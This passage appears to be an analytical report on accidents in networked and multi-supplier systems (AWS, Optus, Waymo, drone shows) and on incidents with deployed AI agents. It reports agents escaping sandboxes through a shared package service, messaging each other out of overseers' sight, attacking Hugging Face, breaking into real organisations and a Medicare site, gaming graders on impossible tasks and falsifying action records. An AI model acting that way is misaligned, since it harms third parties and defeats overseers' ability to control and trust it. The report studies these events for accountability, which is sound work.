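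A ward also lacks some of the information available in the experiments. Barrak's method needs the correct answer to every question, and he suggests using unit tests or other agents as substitutes, but these can be wrong. If the wholesaler runs its own agent, the hospital may see only that agent's messages, as in the output-only logs that reduced step-level accuracy to 17 per cent. Rerunning the agents can show what they would have written after a different plan, but not what the patient's condition would have been.

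An attribution program could still save an investigator time by suggesting where to start reading. But even in favourable tests, such programs named the wrong agent about one time in three and the wrong step about seven times in ten, so their output would be weak evidence for disciplining someone or declaring a system repaired. Direct tests of the checker could support a stronger claim. By the rule used for the centrifuge, the checker would have to catch about 3,000 planted errors without a miss for the hospital to be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. The planted errors would also have to resemble those that nurses and planners really make.

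## Investigations of accidents in networked and multi-supplier systems

A hospital that plants errors to test its checker can plant only those its staff think of. Accident investigators work back from actual harm to its causes, which may include a combination that nobody had thought of testing. Recent failures at a cloud company, a phone network, a robotaxi fleet and two drone shows all involved such combinations. The accounts of these failures vary in independence. Government investigators examined the drone shows, the phone company's own board commissioned the review of its outage, and the cloud and robotaxi companies explained their failures themselves.

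### Two programs that erased an address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out virtual machines and other computing services, like those that run the hospital's route planner. At 11.48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs could no longer make new connections to DynamoDB, an AWS database service, in northern Virginia. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the automatic system that publishes the database's network addresses.

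AWS changes these addresses often, to spread the traffic and to avoid faulty equipment. One program, the Planner, writes plans that list the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies work independently in separate locations, so that the others can carry on if one fails. With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A picks up plan 100, checks that it is newer than the plan in use, and begins to apply it. Unusual delays hold it up.
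2. The Planner meanwhile writes plans 101 to 140.
3. Enactor B quickly applies plan 140 everywhere, then starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. Enactor A finally reaches the database's main entry and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. It does not check the plan's age again.
5. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is old, although it is now in use. The main entry no longer contains any addresses.

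The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply another plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand.

Enactor A's check was correct when it ran but out of date by the time Enactor A acted on it. The same could happen in the quarry if a hauler compared command numbers too early, so numbering the commands helps only if the hauler compares them at the moment it obeys. Redundancy also contributed, because this sequence could not have happened with a single Enactor. However, if that Enactor had failed, all updates would have stopped.

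Engineers identified the problem within an hour and restored the addresses by 2.25 am, but the disruption lasted until 2.20 pm. Virtual machines that were already running kept working, but customers had trouble starting new ones. AWS manages its physical servers through short-term leases, which expire unless a program that depends on DynamoDB keeps renewing them. When the database recovered, so many servers needed new leases that the attempts timed out and had to be queued again. AWS had no established procedure for recovering from this. Its engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that managed the leases.

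A second backlog then delayed the network settings for new machines. Automatic health checks tested some of these machines before their settings arrived, marked them as faulty and took working equipment out of service. The engineers had to turn off part of this protection to restore the capacity. If the hospital had planned to start its backup route planner only when the main one failed, the backup might not have started that morning.

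Customers who kept copies of their data in other regions could use those, although the copies lagged behind. But some failures crossed regions. Customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, lost one way of running queries in every region for about an hour and a half, because a defect made the service look up users in northern Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate customers because an account system sent it invalid answers. AWS had designed the centre to bypass that system if requests to it failed, but not if it returned wrong answers. Bjerknes and Winfield's robots had a similar weakness, since a robot that kept signalling after its motors failed did more harm than one that had failed completely.

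AWS controlled every program in this chain. In its summary, AWS attributes the outage to a "latent defect" and apologises to customers. In Porter and colleagues' terms, this identifies a cause but leaves open who had the duty to find the defect. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the timing fault and add protection against wrong plans.

### An upgrade that cut off emergency calls

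After midnight on 18 September 2025, Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, and its contractor Nokia began a routine upgrade of a firewall, which filters network traffic. The two firms had divided the work between them. The upgrade went wrong, and for almost 14 hours most calls through the affected part of the network to Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number, failed. The affected area covered Western Australia, South Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Kerry Schott, a business executive, reviewed the failure for the Optus board, which published her findings that December.

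RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reported that the review found at least ten mistakes. Optus gave Nokia incorrect instructions. Nokia then chose and approved an incorrect method, which shut down key equipment without redirecting the calls that went through it. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls.

This difference probably helped hide the fault. Callers made 605 attempts to reach Triple Zero, and about 75 per cent failed, according to *Australia's Optus September Outage Review Flags Urgent Protocol Gaps*, a digest of press coverage by Ground News. Around 450 calls therefore failed in 14 hours, or one every two minutes across an area larger than western Europe. Anyone watching the total number of calls could easily have missed these failures. Testing the emergency route separately after the upgrade would have been a more direct check.

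Five callers told Optus's call centre that they could not get through to triple zero, a failure the engineers' checks had missed, but the call centre did not escalate their warnings. Michael West Media's *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (2025) reported that the review found gaps in process, accountability and escalation, and that two deaths were related to unconnected calls. Early reports had put the death toll at four.

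The callers' own phones should have provided another protection. When a phone cannot use its own network for an emergency call, it can "camp on" to a competitor's. TelSoc's *News and Events*, a bulletin for the Australian telecoms industry, described the question of why this failed for so many calls as a deeper issue than the mistakes that started the outage. The phones may still have detected an Optus signal and so not looked for another network. This protection depends on phone makers, the caller's network and its competitors, and none of them can test all of it alone.

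The Australian government already knew that nobody oversaw the whole service. It had accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of an earlier Optus outage in November 2023. One was for a Triple Zero custodian with "end-to-end oversight", according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure. The telecoms regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority, also investigated that outage. It can enforce the emergency-call rules, but it does not choose upgrade methods or monitor each call.

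Schott found fault with both companies. ChannelNews' *Optus Outsourcing Blamed For Loss of Control In Deadly Triple Zero Outage* went further and described the review as finding that Optus lost effective control of its network operations by outsourcing critical work offshore. Optus accepted all 21 of Schott's recommendations. Its chairman said the company would impose financial penalties on staff it held accountable and dismiss them "in appropriate cases", according to the Australian Computer Society's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. These measures may be fair to the families of those who died, but staff who expect dismissal may tell the next reviewer less. The regulator and the Australian Senate were still conducting their own inquiries in December 2025.

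### Robotaxis that all needed help at once

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that driverless taxis run by Waymo stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing after the traffic lights went out.

Waymo programs its vehicles to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A vehicle may also ask Waymo's remote staff to confirm that its choice is safe. Waymo said in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that its vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the day of the San Francisco blackout, but that the blackout caused a concentrated spike in these requests. The staff fell behind, and vehicles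 waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

A staffing level that looks generous can fail in this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that remote staff can answer ten requests a minute and usually receive two. If vehicles send requests independently, more than ten will arrive in the same minute only about once in twelve weeks, and the staff will soon catch up. Now suppose that a blackout raises the rate to 15 a minute. The queue grows by five a minute, so after half an hour 150 vehicles are waiting, and the next request will take 15 minutes to be answered. The servers at AWS overwhelmed the leasing system similarly, because one event made them all need attention at once.

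Waiting for confirmation is cautious for one vehicle at one junction, but when a whole fleet does it, stationary cars can fill the streets. The hospital's cart and cabinet blocked a corridor in the same way, by following a sensible rule. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law at Stanford University, some robotaxis were blocking others. Staff may then need to free the vehicles in a particular order, which is difficult if the remote-help system treats each vehicle as independent.

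The electricity company controlled the power supply, the police took over some junctions, and Waymo controlled the vehicles and the remote staff. The confirmation check failed. According to the trade outlet IoT Insider, Waymo said the blackout exposed limits in processes it had designed during early deployment. A small fleet might never have sent enough confirmation requests to reveal the problem.

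As the blackout continued, Waymo told its vehicles to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company promised a software update to let the vehicles cross dark junctions "more decisively". The update should shorten the queue, but vehicles will sometimes proceed where a person would previously have checked the decision. Whether that is safer depends on how often staff corrected those decisions.

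In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributed the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of dark traffic lights, and accepted that its own slow responses had added to it. This is Waymo's assessment of its own role. Koopman, the engineer who criticised bootstrapping, told Insurance Journal that regulators should now require proof that the vehicles can handle an earthquake. That would be a harder test, since an earthquake could damage roads and phone links as well as the power supply.

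### Two drone shows

Drones in a show fly close together, but they cooperate less than the word "swarm" suggests. Unlike the e-pucks, which responded to their neighbours, each drone in the Melbourne show described below flew its own timed route, about 1.5 metres from the next drone. None carried sensors for avoiding collisions, so each drone's safety depended on the others being in the right place at the right time.

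On 21 December 2024, the company Sky Elements launched a show with 500 drones over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Some collided soon after take-off, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He needed open-heart surgery. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash*, the drone was travelling at about 45 miles an hour when it struck him.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its final report in September 2026. WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a local radio station's account, lists several errors in the settings. The pilot had placed the centre of the show about 5 metres from its correct position over the launch site, so the software assigned the drones the wrong routes and some crossed on the way up. An adjustment to the centre also reached only 498 of the 500 drones. The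 show's heading was wrong by about 7 degrees, and the misalignment brought the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. Even a small heading error can matter at the edge of a show, since a rotation of 7 degrees moves a point 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres.

The last error concerned the geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers an automatic response when a drone crosses it. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced its standard buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting. With the wider buffer, a stray drone could go farther before it reached the boundary, on the side where the audience had less room than planned.

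NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes Sky Elements' preflight checks and its comparison of the software on the show's computers. About five drones would not accept their launch data, and the crew was still working on the problem five minutes before the show. After a restart, every drone showed green except two, which the crew removed. The green lights indicated that the drones were ready to fly, but not that their routes began above the launch grid. The company left the pilot to compare the settings with the actual site and had no formal process for a second person to verify them.

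On 14 July 2023, the Australian Traffic Network launched 500 drones from a wharf for a show in Melbourne. The show failed because of the wind, and 427 of the drones ended up in the harbour. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025) reconstructs the flight from the drones' data, security cameras and a recording of the control computer's screen.

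The drones' published wind limit was 15.6 knots. Before launch, the crew measured 12 to 14 knots at ground level, and the pilot remarked that nobody had checked the gusts at the height where the drones would fly. The pilot was also dealing with a boat's mast in the drones' path, a software function they had never used, a colleague who was unreachable for eight minutes, and a client who wanted to know whether the show would go ahead. Thirteen minutes before take-off, the pilot told the client that it would.

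Fifteen seconds after the first drones took off, the computer showed errors indicating that 45 of them were out of position. Over the next 30 seconds it showed errors for 78 more, bringing the total to almost a quarter of the swarm. The drones then moved automatically towards the show area, where the wind was more than twice the limit. The pilot ordered them to hold position, but the first order failed because the pilot had not selected which drones should receive it. A second order, five seconds later, reached every drone that was still connected. Within about a minute, the computer had lost contact with almost 400 drones.

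The computer had displayed the wind speed affecting the drones throughout the flight, but the pilot didn't know about this display. The software had no alarm for excessive wind, and the operator had no procedure to check that its pilots knew the relevant functions. Having 500 drones provided no redundancy, because the same wind pushed many of them out of place together. If the software had automatically held the swarm above the wharf once, for example, 50 drones were out of position, it could have kept the swarm from entering the stronger wind. The operator has since added several points in the launch sequence at which the crew must decide whether to continue.

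Stopping a drone show is not necessarily safe either. The Orlando pilot let the remaining drones finish because he thought pausing the show and recovering them in mid-air would be more dangerous, and they landed without further trouble. In Melbourne, many drones were holding position as ordered when the computer lost contact with them, although the ATSB attributed this to the wind rather than to the order to hold.

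### Where the investigators placed responsibility

| Case | Combination that caused the failure | Check that missed it | Who gave the account | Where it places responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, October 2025 | A late update replaced a newer one, and a clean-up deleted it | One check of the plan's age, before the delay | AWS | A latent software defect |
| Optus, September 2025 | Equipment shut down, and emergency calls found no other route | Nokia's approval of the method; the call centre | Schott, for the Optus board | Optus and Nokia |
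| Waymo, December 2025 | A blackout made many vehicles ask for help at once | Confirmation by remote staff | Waymo | Mainly the scale of the blackout, partly its own delays |
| Orlando, December 2024 | A wrong centre and heading put drones on crossing routes near the crowd | The pilot's preflight checks | NTSB | The pilot, with no independent check by the company |
| Melbourne, July 2023 | Strong wind pushed many drones out of place together | Wind readings at ground level; a display with no alarm | ATSB | The pilot's decisions, the operator's procedures and the software's design |

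In both drone accidents, a busy pilot missed something important, the company had no procedure that would have caught the omission, and the software let the show continue. Yet the NTSB named the Orlando pilot's failure to position the show correctly as the probable cause, while the ATSB described contributions from the pilot, the operator and the software in Melbourne. The difference is partly justified, because the Orlando pilot had set the position himself, whereas the Melbourne pilot overlooked a display that nobody had made sure they knew about. But naming one probable cause also makes it easier to treat the other factors as background.

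The FAA, the American aviation regulator, reported a licence suspension for multiple safety violations at the Orlando show. Sky Elements agreed with the NTSB's findings and said that its procedures "were not followed that night". The pilot had real control over the settings and told investigators that running through his checklist again might have made the difference, so he is not simply one of Elish's moral crumple zones. But the company had changed a safety setting less than two weeks earlier without making sure that the change reached his laptop. It now requires two certified pilots, independent verification and locked flight settings, and it could have required all of these before the show.

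### Ordinary failures in intelligent systems

None of these four cases contains the responsibility gap that Matthias described, because none depended on a machine learning something its makers had not foreseen. The AWS programs carried out fixed steps in an unlucky order. At Optus, some people chose the wrong upgrade method and others did not pass on warnings. The drones followed preprogrammed routes, and the Melbourne drones had no way to avoid colliding with one another.

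Autonomy was only part of the cause in Waymo's case. Its vehicles make their own decisions but request confirmation when they are uncertain, whereas a human taxi driver would decide alone. Autonomy therefore created the demand for help, but vehicles blocked streets because their requests had to wait in a queue. The same would have happened with any service that needed central approval, including one whose human drivers had to phone a dispatcher at every dark junction. More decisive driving software would help reduce the requests, while more staff or an automatic order to park would help keep waiting vehicles from blocking streets.

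A swarm can also suffer an ordinary component failure. In March 2025, one of the 540 drones in a British show climbed out of its permitted area, and its motors cut out automatically. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported that vibrations, possibly from a worn motor, had led to a false estimate of the drone's position. The other drones played no part in the accident. Despite the cut-off, the drone landed 50 metres outside the zone reserved for the flight, where people might have been.

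Engineers who add learning machines to a network take on its existing weaknesses. Even a perfectly trained route planner would fail if it could not look up the address of a database it depended on. A language-model agent could also add new mistakes, such as a guessed delivery time, which would pass through the same queues, updates and contractors.

### What accident reports cannot count

An analyst cannot calculate a failure rate from the Orlando and Melbourne reports alone, because the calculation also requires exposure data, meaning the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened. Two serious accidents in a year would be a rate of 1 in 500 if operators flew 1,000 large drone shows that year, but 1 in 50,000 if they flew 100,000.

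The Orlando pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years, but an accident rate of 1 in 300 estimated from his record would be too high. Investigators looked at his record because he had an accident, and pilots with 300 uneventful shows do not appear in accident reports. Waymo's figure of 7,000 junctions has the opposite problem because it counts only successful crossings. A failure rate would also require the number of times a vehicle stopped and blocked the road.

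The choice of which failures to publish adds to this selection bias. According to AWS's *Post-Event Summaries*, the company commits to publishing a summary when an issue has broad and significant customer impact and also meets one of several other conditions, such as affecting a significant percentage of a service's infrastructure. If Enactor A had replaced the newer plan while no clean-up was running, the next plan would probably have corrected the mistake quickly, and customers would have noticed little. Readers therefore cannot tell from the public summaries whether AWS has had many such near misses or none.

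Bias in which events are investigated or reported also affects the comparison between causes. Regulators investigate drones that fall near crowds, and newspapers report robotaxis that block streets, but a learned program that makes slightly worse decisions for a year may never cause an event that anyone investigates. The small number of learning failures among these cases is therefore weak evidence that such failures are rare.

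For the same reason, accident reports cannot show how well a remedy works. The Melbourne operator now takes the sensible precaution of sending up single drones to measure the wind before a show, but if accidents stop, the reports will not show whether the test flights or luck prevented them. The ATSB is investigating the loss of 89 drones at another Australian show, over Sydney Harbour in May 2026, but that case alone will not show whether a remedy works either. Operators could learn more by recording every show, including those they cancel, and every wrong setting that a second pilot catches before launch. If second pilots found a misplaced centre in 5 of 1,000 shows, for example, the industry would have its first estimate of how often a pilot working alone makes the mistake made in Orlando.

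## Incident reports and surveys of deployed software agents

Nobody can count wrong drone settings until operators start recording them. Companies that develop software agents already log much of what their agents do, so they can search the logs for failures that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both searched their logs in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data. The searches revealed break-ins at other organisations, including an Australian government agency.

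### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specific weakness. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents worked in sandboxes, environments separated from the internet and from the company's other systems. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. But the sandboxes all got their software packages from one internal service, and agents used it to leave messages for one another and eventually to reach the internet.

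The research organisations METR and Redwood Research arranged for three people to spend six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attacking agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private collections of code. About 95 per cent of these agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release. The rest ran on a version of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol that lacked the public version's usual safeguards against hacking.

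Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to trick the program that scored the test, and they shared what they found. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt but would give the others information. One agent directed much of this work and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments that agents gave one another.

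Nobody designed this division of labour, so it was emergent behaviour. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, so a test of one agent in one sandbox would have missed them.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were at most about 6 per cent of the total. But more than 90 per cent of the agents using the message board when the attack sped up joined in. The 700 attackers' failures therefore had a common cause, and an analyst cannot count them as independent.

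### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of this before. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking other agents for a file. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and around that time an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden connections. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run whose agents were exchanging messages in the same way, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. The agents' activity overloaded the service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the weaknesses it had found, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way to leave messages.

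According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the messages were. Similarly, Optus's call centre heard about the failed emergency calls but did not pass the warnings on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but as a customer concerned about its own data. It did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July, while investigating a separate alert.

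This history makes it hard to treat the attack as one of Matthias's responsibility gaps. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have predicted that agents would attack Hugging Face in particular. But some staff had already watched agents escape their sandboxes, so by July the company could have foreseen the general kind of harm. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

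### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI and the outside investigators both published their reports on 26 August, but they disagree about why the agents attacked. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, since many had already concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution. Hugging Face sees the attack as more like an accident than a deliberate break-in. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

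The remedy depends on the agents' motive. If they were looking for answers, OpenAI could hide the answers better. If they were trying to get a passing grade on impossible tasks, hiding the answers would leave that incentive in place, and OpenAI would have to remove those tasks or give agents a way to report them.

The reports also differ on whether agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of those they examined, in which an agent had falsified the record of its actions. All were small and obvious tests of the technique, though the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. Both statements can be true if OpenAI's graders use different records or if OpenAI did not observe the same cases. Either way, a developer has to keep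 at least one copy of its logs where the agents cannot alter it.

OpenAI calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". The evidence favours the investigator's view. According to Wijk and colleagues, the creators of ExploitGym had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs were impossible to attack in the intended way. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and its agents had been leaving messages since May. The three conditions were also not independent, because persistent agents with impossible tasks kept searching until they found the messages. Multiplying three small probabilities together would therefore badly underestimate the chance of another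 such attack.

### How independent the investigation was

The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, and they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. But OpenAI agreed the seven questions with them in advance and set the dates they would cover. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, which left out most of the missed warnings. Their scope also excluded how well the safeguards worked and how the behaviour developed in training.

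The three investigators had six days to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They could not have done this unaided, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught these agents making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents they were studying, and could not rule out that the reading agents had lied. A checker that runs on the same model as the system it checks is a weak safeguard, as it would be in the hospital's ordering system.

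A commenter on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, objected to OpenAI's terms and asked for "NTSB-level access". The comparison is fair, because the NTSB chose what to examine after the Orlando drone show, whereas OpenAI could decide what the investigators saw. Their report is still much stronger evidence than AWS's summary of its own outage, because outsiders read the raw records and contradicted OpenAI on two points. METR wants later investigations to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it, which it expects could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

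### Tests that reached real companies

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. It found three incidents among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). All three involved a test environment belonging to Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for Anthropic. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs, or about 1 in 23,500, in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

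In these tests, Claude had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a secret. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that it instead broke into the systems of three real organisations, using basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* reports that three different models were involved and that all of them mistook the real systems for part of the simulation.

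This differs from the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds. Claude's instructions were safe only if every machine it could reach belonged to the test. The contract between the developer and the test environment failed in the same way as the network supplier's half-second guarantee in the hospital. Training Claude to refuse out-of-bounds attacks would not have been enough, because it also needed a reliable way to tell where the boundary was.

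Three parties contributed to the break-ins. Irregular's environment gave the models a path to the internet. Anthropic ran the models without the classifiers and monitoring it uses for public versions, although it says the models had kept their safety training. The organisations that were broken into had weak security, which was a cause by Porter and colleagues' criterion because the break-ins would have failed without it. But these organisations had not agreed to the tests or known about them, so they had no duty to make them safe.

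Anthropic said that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This commits it to making the repairs without saying who was at fault. The commitment is useful because a developer and a contractor can easily leave the same check to each other. However, Irregular's other customers would still need to know what was wrong with the environment, and they can't learn that from Anthropic's commitment.

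Google may have had a similar incident. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* mentions that Google's Gemini gained access to three real companies during a security test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's earliest incident was in April. The mention is brief and second-hand, so it adds little evidence. Lowenstein Sandler had warned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry-wide pattern. All these cases came from hacking tests, so they are a narrow sample of what agents do.

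### Eighty-eight days at Medicare

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. The agent was researching Australian medical spending for an internal evaluation that was not a hacking test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructed the delays that followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November.

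| Period | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI reviewed old runs and had recorded the break-in by the end of this period |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI investigated before telling Services Australia |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 days | Services Australia found OpenAI's email, confirmed the weakness and took the website offline |

OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 am to a public address for reporting security problems. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. After confirming the weakness, they rated the incident low impact, and the prime minister's office heard about it only on 19 September.

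Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before giving notice. He said it had since learned to give notice even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Giving early notice is the better policy in a case like this, because the agency could protect itself by switching off a website that held only statistics.

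If OpenAI had told the agency within three days of recording the break-in, the delay would have shrunk from 88 days to about 62. Most of those 62 days passed before OpenAI found the break-in, so a reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that part of the delay. Shortening it would have required OpenAI to check its agents' logs sooner or Services Australia to notice the intruder.

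| Break-in | Who noticed first | When the developer told the organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 9 days after the attack began |
| Three organisations in Anthropic's tests | Anthropic | 3 to 4 months after the earliest break-in |
| Medicare statistics website | OpenAI | 83 days after the break-in |

Only Hugging Face is known to have noticed a break-in on its own. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's tests said they had detected nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Break-ins by a developer's agents may therefore go unnoticed if the developer does not search its logs.

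Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen Medicare patient records, and that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". Marles also said that the agent's dealings with three other government websites appeared to be entirely normal. Documents released later show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of the three, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before it turned to Medicare. A count of break-ins would leave out this attempt, but a near miss like this could have warned OpenAI what the agent might do next.

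This agent had an ordinary research task, which also weakens the reassuring explanation that agents in the other cases broke into systems because someone had asked them to practise hacking. However, it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case does not show that a customer's research assistant would do the same.

The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into its handling of the incident on 10 November. They included considering compulsory reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The government did not release the review's findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported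 that the prime minister had promised to examine why government systems missed the agent. The answer could help other agencies with old websites.

### What ordinary firms were running

Most organisations use agents for more routine work. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, asked people from online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups about their agents. Inside firms, agents mostly wrote code, did research or arranged meetings, and a person or a program could check the results. Agents that dealt with customers had narrow jobs, such as extracting information from documents or answering questions from a handbook. An agent that passed a customer to another usually passed on the whole conversation, so the second agent had little need to make the kind of guess that sent the hospital's blood to the theatre twelve hours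 late.

Firms still rarely connected agents on purpose outside software development. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack were not supposed to be connected, and they found one another through a shared package service. Reid and colleagues observe that office agents working for different people may also interact through shared documents, calendars or code. A firm could therefore truthfully report that it has no multi-agent system even though its agents read and act on one another's notes.

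Members of the public have also started to send their own agents, such as the open-ended assistant OpenClaw, to use companies' customer services. A shop with a single chatbot may then be part of a two-agent system without knowing it.

The consultation was also small. Reid and colleagues thank ten people for advice on industry practice. Even if they had picked ten firms at random and found that none had connected its agents, the true share of firms with connected agents could still be as high as 26 per cent, because a random sample of ten would then include no such firm about 5 per cent of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Their sample was not random, and they describe their findings as a snapshot of a rapidly changing market.

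### Why a hacking test cannot give a chatbot's failure rate

A hospital cannot use OpenAI's tests to estimate how often its own chatbot will misbehave, even though the tests produced a great deal of data. OpenAI tested a research model that no customer can buy, with safeguards off, on tasks that were sometimes impossible. It also gave some agents far more time to reason than its products allow, and found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the message board.

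OpenAI reports that in early experiments, adding the instructions and software that surround its public products could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. The claim favours OpenAI's own products, and it describes what the safeguards can achieve, not what they always do. Even if it is accurate, the hospital cannot estimate its chatbot's failure rate by dividing the research model's attack rate by 100. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the research model attacks something outside its sandbox in 1 run in 1,000, and that the safeguards reduce this to 1 in 100,000. The hospital's chatbot receives requests for linen and blood, and its only tool may be an order form. It might never attack another organisation and still send a robot to an empty bay once in every 200 orders, which ExploitGym does not measure. Anthropic's 1 in 23,500 has the same limitation,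 as do the failure rates of laboratory teams.

The tests can show that a kind of failure is possible, and under what conditions. The hospital could ask whether its agents share any service where they could leave messages, what they do when a task is impossible, and who can stop them.

### Opposite biases

Like accident reports, published incidents leave out uneventful use, so they tend to make agents look more dangerous than they usually are. They also come mainly from a few companies that develop the most capable models and have both the logs and the staff to search them. Accounts from the firms that Reid and colleagues consulted may have the opposite bias. An insurer that has approved a narrow chatbot can describe it confidently but may not know which agents its employees use without permission. People who agree to discuss their company's practices may also work for the more careful companies.

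These biases can't be assumed to cancel out, because nobody knows how large either one is. Incident reports can understate the total number of failures while overstating how dangerous the typical agent is. OpenAI discussed one case, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. The company said at the time that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Without a standard, one developer may publish every attempt to get round a restriction, while another publishes only the break-ins that did damage.

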